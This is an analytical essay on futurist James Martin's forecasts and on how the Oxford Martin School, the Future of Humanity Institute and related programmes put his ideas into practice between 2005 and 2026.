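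Martin's main argument still holds after the correction. It depends on the century being make-or-break for civilisation, and an even chance of a disastrous setback is bad enough for that. Tickell doubted even that, having "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense". But Martin no longer has a figure for extinction, because Rees's guess is compatible with a 1% or a 20% chance of it.

Some estimates were higher. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, though his figure includes disasters that leave people alive. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction over five centuries at 30% or more. Both figures are matters of judgement. Martin does not seem to have settled on a view. He wrote in his list of mega-problems that humanity has "a relatively high probability of not surviving the century", but he told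 a Bermuda newspaper that he saw no challenge to the survival of the species.

### Why Martin stayed an optimist

Martin liked to say that if he could choose any time to live, he would be a teenager now, in a country with great education. People told him he was crazy and asked why he wouldn't pick a safe time, like the 1950s. He answered that people then were terrified of the hydrogen bomb, and that teenagers a century ago were heading for the trenches. He expected wealth to grow much faster than population, and thought that most solutions to the mega-problems were not technically difficult. According to the abstract of his Oxford lecture *The Transformation of Humankind*, humanity can for the first time study its own situation and devise powerful ways to deal with it. His most important reason was that young people could make more difference now than at any other time.

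These are mostly reasons to think a good outcome is possible, which Martin knew was different from thinking it likely. He was writing partly for people so depressed about the future that they had given up on doing anything. Rees, similarly, found that many colleagues thought a catastrophe more likely than he did and saw him as an optimist, which he was happy to be called.

Martin's enthusiasm for particular technologies is harder to defend. Publishers Weekly found the book exhilarating and thought-provoking, but also "just plain crazy in its zeal for emerging technologies". The reviewer mentioned superhuman strength, the reversal of global warming and lives of 1,000 years or more, though twenty years later the longest human life on record is still 122 years.

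### The forecasts so far

In 2010 Martin told Newman that in 30 years machines would do 80% of existing jobs better and more cheaply than people. He thought this could bring mass unemployment but also much more leisure. Newman was sceptical, because social scientists in the 1960s had promised an age of leisure by the end of the century, but people with BlackBerrys were answering work emails at home.

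Martin's forecast runs until 2040. By late 2026, AI systems can do a large part of many office jobs, especially in programming, but most people of working age in rich countries still have jobs, and people still do the plumbing and nursing. Employment is an imperfect test of the forecast because Martin was predicting what machines would do better and more cheaply, and employers may be slow to use them.

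Martin's forecast of the Singularity is too vague to be proved wrong soon, because "decades from now" sets no deadline. But the process he described has partly begun. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research, though people still direct the work. Nobody can yet tell whether this will become the chain reaction he expected or slow down when it meets obstacles that more intelligence can't quickly overcome, such as experiments that take years.

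He was less accurate about what the machines would be like. The leading systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and a single one can discuss law, write poetry and prove theorems, with increasing depth. This breadth matters for his hopes of a gentle Singularity, because he expected the transitions to come separately, field by field. However, engineers train these systems instead of writing out their rules, and can't fully explain how they work, which is fairly close to what Martin meant by breeding.

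## How the School put Martin's ideas into practice, 2005 to 2026

Before he founded the School, Martin had promised Oxford £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation, a sum that could rise above £1 million a year over 20 years. Times Higher Education described this as the biggest gift to a British university by a former student. Garner (2005) reports in *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School* that Martin was interested in the questions of what civilised behaviour should be in this century and "how should our children behave". The School absorbed the institute when it opened in June 2005.

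### The money and the design

Reports of the size of the 2005 gift differ. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) gives both £60 million and $100 million, but £60 million was worth about $109 million that month, so at least one figure is rounded. *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, from the European Commission's research news service, CORDIS, reports £3 million a year with no end date. This is probably the same money, since a university invests an endowment and spends a small part of it each year, and £3 million is 5% of £60 million. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough) puts the gift at over £70 million without a breakdown.

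The School had no building at first, and a press officer told Guinnessy that it was "a virtual school in a way". Its hub consisted of a director, a small administrative staff and about ten fellows. Its "spokes" were research institutes that the School could replace as its interests changed. Ten started in 2005, on subjects such as ageing, migration, new infections, climate policy and the human mind. Most had funding for three years, based on a project outline with clear objectives. The exception was the Institute for Science and Civilisation, whose job was to pull the other institutes' work together.

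Even if the hub had cost nothing, £3 million a year would have given each institute only £300,000. In 2008 the School stopped funding two of them, the climate policy group and a World Education Institute.

In March 2009 Martin offered another $50 million if other donors would match it within a year. Despite the financial crisis, 30 donors did, including charities, companies and research bodies. The School announced that the combined $100 million would support 19 projects, on subjects including cities, vaccine design and the manipulation of the brain. The School took its present name in 2010, the year the challenge ended.

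### Which features came from Martin's ideas

The School opened before *The Meaning of the 21st Century* was published, but both came from the same outlook. Direct evidence links some of the School's features to that outlook.

The School followed Martin most clearly in mixing disciplines. Martin told Guinnessy that university researchers had become too specialised. He told Garner that Oxford had encouraged students to attend lectures outside their subject when he studied there, but that students now spent all their time on one subject, "desperately trying to get good grades". The School's aim of finding practical solutions also came from Martin. In *Ideas into Action*, the School's report on its first ten years, Chris Patten, then the university's chancellor, recalls that Martin set out this aim in their first serious conversation.

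Martin's leverage factors, small actions with very large effects, are harder to find. The School uses the word "leverage" about fundraising. According to *Ideas into Action*, it invested £50 million in research over ten years, which helped researchers to bring in a further £184 million, a "268% leverage". But a further £184 million would be 368% of £50 million. The percentage is correct if £184 million was the total, including £134 million from other funders. Ian Goldin, the founding director, writes in the same document that other funders had "more than tripled" the resources available, which also fits that total. £134 million is a good return on £50 million, though some of these scientists would presumably have won grants anyway, and raising money for research has a much smaller effect than eradicating smallpox.

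The School's selection rules come closer to what Martin had in mind. Applicants have to explain why the School, rather than another funder, should pay for their idea. A modest grant can make a large difference if the work would otherwise not happen. This rule follows the same logic as Martin's leverage factors, though it is an inference that they influenced it.

In 2005 Martin told Garner that he wanted human solutions more than technological ones, but by 2012 the School was also funding work on nanotechnology, quantum devices, tidal turbines and solar cells. This shift may have come partly from the matched funding, which gave outside donors a say in what the School did. Martin probably did not mind much, since he provided half of that money and wanted clean energy sooner.

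Martin also wanted the Transition Generation to learn how the mega-problems connect, but the School he paid for mainly does research. More than 20,000 people attended its events in ten years, a small part of a generation. The School has probably done most for this educational aim through Our World in Data, a free website of charts on poverty, health, energy and many other subjects. The School counts the site among its main achievements and says it has reached millions of people.

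### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), one of the ten original institutes, took on the questions about superhuman machines, altered humans and extinction. Nick Bostrom, then a young philosopher at Oxford, heard from a colleague, Julian Savulescu, that Martin was planning to fund research on the future, and put his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for its biggest donors, but Ough, who recounts the story, warns that the details are hazy after twenty years. Bostrom received a small part of Martin's gift, enough to pay a few people for three years, and used it to start FHI.

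*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history of the institute (FHI) by a researcher who joined it in January 2006. Sandberg thinks the most surprising thing about FHI is that it started at all, because academic funders like subjects with prestige, a track record and an obvious home in a department, and FHI's subjects had none of these. Martin provided the first money, argued for FHI when he visited Oxford and took a special interest in its research. Within the School, FHI's role was to look ahead for long-term, overarching issues while the other institutes dealt with more specific ones. Sandberg, who admits that his account is not unbiased, writes that Martin's view of a "make or break century" with many interwoven problems fitted FHI very well.

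For the first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was paying for a project on it, and Sandberg recalls that they sometimes had to study less relevant things to pay the bills. In 2008 they organised a conference on global catastrophic risks. People who worried about asteroids, nuclear war or machine intelligence had mostly worked separately until then, and the conference helped turn them into a research community.

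The Oxford Martin School's page *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of the School's direct funding of FHI. By then the School had provided £1.3 million. It continued to support FHI through a new programme, the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom had begun directing in 2011. Sandberg counts the £1.2 million the programme brought in between 2012 and 2014 as FHI income. Altogether the School supplied about 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016.

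During those years Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk. He began it in 2009, and its chapter on artificial intelligence grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). A good part of the money behind *Superintelligence* therefore came from Martin's School, although Martin had called the doomsday version of the Singularity unconvincing. The book was a bestseller, and it did more than any other of its time to make the danger from superhuman machines a respectable subject. FHI closed in April 2024, after years of friction with Oxford's Philosophy Faculty, which housed it.

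### The 47% estimate

The future-technology programme also led to the School's most quoted number. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Maike Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation over perhaps the next decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged whether computers could do all the main tasks in each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on these judgements, using official data on how much each occupation needs skills such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, and they counted jobs in occupations above 70% as high risk. The share of jobs at risk was 87% in accommodation and food services and 54% in finance and insurance.

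Sandberg describes the result as widely cited and misunderstood. Frey and Osborne had estimated what machines would be able to do, but many people took the result as a forecast that nearly half of workers would lose their jobs. The estimate did not cover whether employers would buy the machines or what new jobs might appear. It also rests on those first 70 judgements, made by experts who did not foresee how soon computers would write fluently. Ten years later, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Agentic inequality*, Frey and Osborne found that AI systems that generate text and images had widened the range of work open to automation, and expected these systems to make many jobs easier for people with lower skills.

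Martin had picked out the future of work as a subject at the start. In 2005 he told Garner that "you are going to lose more and more jobs to automation", and it was one of the first two issues the School planned to take up, along with the climate. There is no sign that he suggested the study itself. The School set up a separate programme on the subject in 2015, with money from the bank Citi, and still had a Programme on the Future of Work in 2025.

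### Short-termism and the Commission

In September 2012, while Martin was alive, the School set up the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations. Pascal Lamy, the former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired it, and its 19 members included the economists Amartya Sen and Nicholas Stern and the astronomer Martin Rees. They started from the problem that politicians do not look beyond the next election and business leaders are caught in short reporting cycles. This is almost exactly the first of Martin's three reasons why nobody pulls the levers. The Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin 1933 –2013* (2014), a tribute on the first anniversary of his death, confirms that he was committed to the Commission's aims.

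The Commission published *Now for the Long Term* in October 2013, with 15 recommendations. People in 171 countries viewed it online more than a million times, and commissioners took it to the heads of the UN and the International Monetary Fund. This is evidence that the report was easy to find and the commissioners were well connected, but not that any government started to plan further ahead.

A less famous School programme, on human rights for future generations, contributed to a more concrete result. It was one of several partners in a Welsh Government project that led to the Well-being of Future Generations Act, which requires public bodies in Wales to take account of the long-term effects of their decisions. Wales has only about three million people, but the Act is the kind of rule that Martin thought politicians would never make for themselves.

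### The School since Martin's death

The School moved into a permanent home in the centre of Oxford in October 2013, four months after Martin died. Goldin left the directorship in 2016. Achim Steiner, formerly head of the UN's environment programme, was director briefly before returning to the UN. He came back to the School as a senior fellow in January 2026. Sir Charles Godfray, a population biologist who already led the School's work on food, has been director since February 2018.

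By October 2025 the School had supported more than 100 programmes. It still works much as it did in 2005, with a small centre and temporary research teams, though it awards larger sums. In *Opportunities for research funding*, a call for proposals with a deadline in January 2027, the School offers between £250,000 and £1 million over two to five years. Applicants must come from at least two departments, and the School wants "high-risk high-reward" ideas that the usual funders would turn down.

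In 2025 researchers put forward more than 60 ideas for programmes, and the School chose four (Oxford Martin School, 2025). One programme studies how droughts, floods and heatwaves affect children, and another tries to forecast which technologies, including artificial intelligence, will advance and spread fastest. The other two are about distributing scarce medicines in poorer countries and finding alternatives to prison.

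The Oxford Martin School announced four more in October 2026, with about £1 million each. One team will look for safer antifungal drugs in rotifers, microscopic animals that have picked up thousands of genes from microbes and use some of them to fight off fungi. Another will study how the immune system ages, and a third will test whether hydrogen for fertiliser could come from natural reactions underground. The fourth will study why the world is not switching from fossil fuels to electricity faster, even though electric alternatives already exist in many sectors. Martin asked a similar question about why people do not use the solutions they already have.

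### The return to artificial intelligence

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is the School's largest current link to Martin's worries about machines. Osborne leads it with Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations. It combines policy research with technical work on AI systems and trains graduates for jobs in government, industry and civil society. Its research topics include how countries could check that others are keeping to an agreement on AI, and how to share AI's benefits. In 2026 it published the results of six roundtables with 62 institutional investors on how shareholders could help govern AI companies.

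The Initiative's influence is hard to judge from outside. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) credits it with informing regulation at the UN and in the EU, Britain and the United States, and mentions affiliates in senior posts at the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI safety institute. Former colleagues in those posts probably help to spread its ideas, but the School is describing its own success and does not name a rule that exists because of the Initiative.

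The people involved do take the extreme dangers seriously. Osborne and another Oxford researcher, Michael Cohen, warned a parliamentary committee that AI could "kill everyone" (Cherwell, *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*). *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) argues more carefully that nobody can say whether AI is slipping out of human control, because the instruments for measuring its safety are not good enough. It adds that better instruments would help to rein in both the systems and the companies that own them. The technical controls that Martin wanted would need such instruments first, since nobody can tell whether a control works without a way to test it.

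### Two readings of the legacy

In the Oxford Martin School's *20 Years of Impact* (2025), Oxford's vice-chancellor, Irene Tracey, describes the School as "staying faithful to the original challenge" of solving the biggest problems of the time by working across disciplines. The School's page about its founder says that his optimistic vision "runs through everything we do". A university has good reason to tell the public that it is using a donor's money as the donor wished, but the School's list of programmes supports Tracey. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin School's *Programmes* had 30 entries, many of which correspond to mega-problems such as climate change, damage to the oceans, pandemics, food and poverty.

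A second reading is that the School kept Martin's practical problem-solving, while work on extinction and superhuman AI grew mostly outside it. Only two of the School's 30 programmes had artificial intelligence in their names, and none had nuclear weapons, human enhancement or extinction. FHI grew to about 40 people after the School's money ended. Its biggest funder was Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, which gave it a single grant of £13.3 million in 2018, more than five times what the School had provided in total. FHI's AI governance team left the university in 2021 to become independent. Cambridge started a centre on existential risk in 2012, with FHI's administrator as its first executive director.

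The School's rules help to explain this. In *Tackling the challenges of the 21st century*, a brochure from about 2014, the first test for a project was whether its topic was "of global scale and future significance". In the current call, the first test is whether the project addresses "a contemporary challenge of global significance", and applicants must show how policymakers or practitioners would use the results. Work on a cheaper solar cell or a better vaccine would meet these requirements more easily than a philosopher's five-year study of the long-term future of intelligent life, which is roughly what Bostrom proposed in 2005.

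But the end of FHI's grant is weak evidence that the School lost interest in FHI's subject. The School sees its role as starting new fields, and it has stopped funding most of its original institutes. *Ideas into Action* counts the centres that FHI's research inspired elsewhere among the School's successes, which is reasonable because the School funded FHI when hardly anyone else would. Extinction was never Martin's main fear, so the School is not neglecting his central concern by working on food and infections. He also gave money separately to the centre in Monterey that studies nuclear and biological weapons, which may be one reason the School has done little work on them.

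The School has departed further from Martin in how it handles the connections between problems. He thought the century's dangers had to be understood together, and in 2005 the School asked one institute to connect the work of the others and another to study the far future. In 2015 it began choosing a theme for each year's competition, and the current call has no theme. An open competition is a good way to find excellent projects, and each project has to work across departments. But the mix of projects depends on what researchers happen to propose, and the programmes chosen in 2026, on fungi, immune cells, hydrogen and electricity, have little to do with one another.
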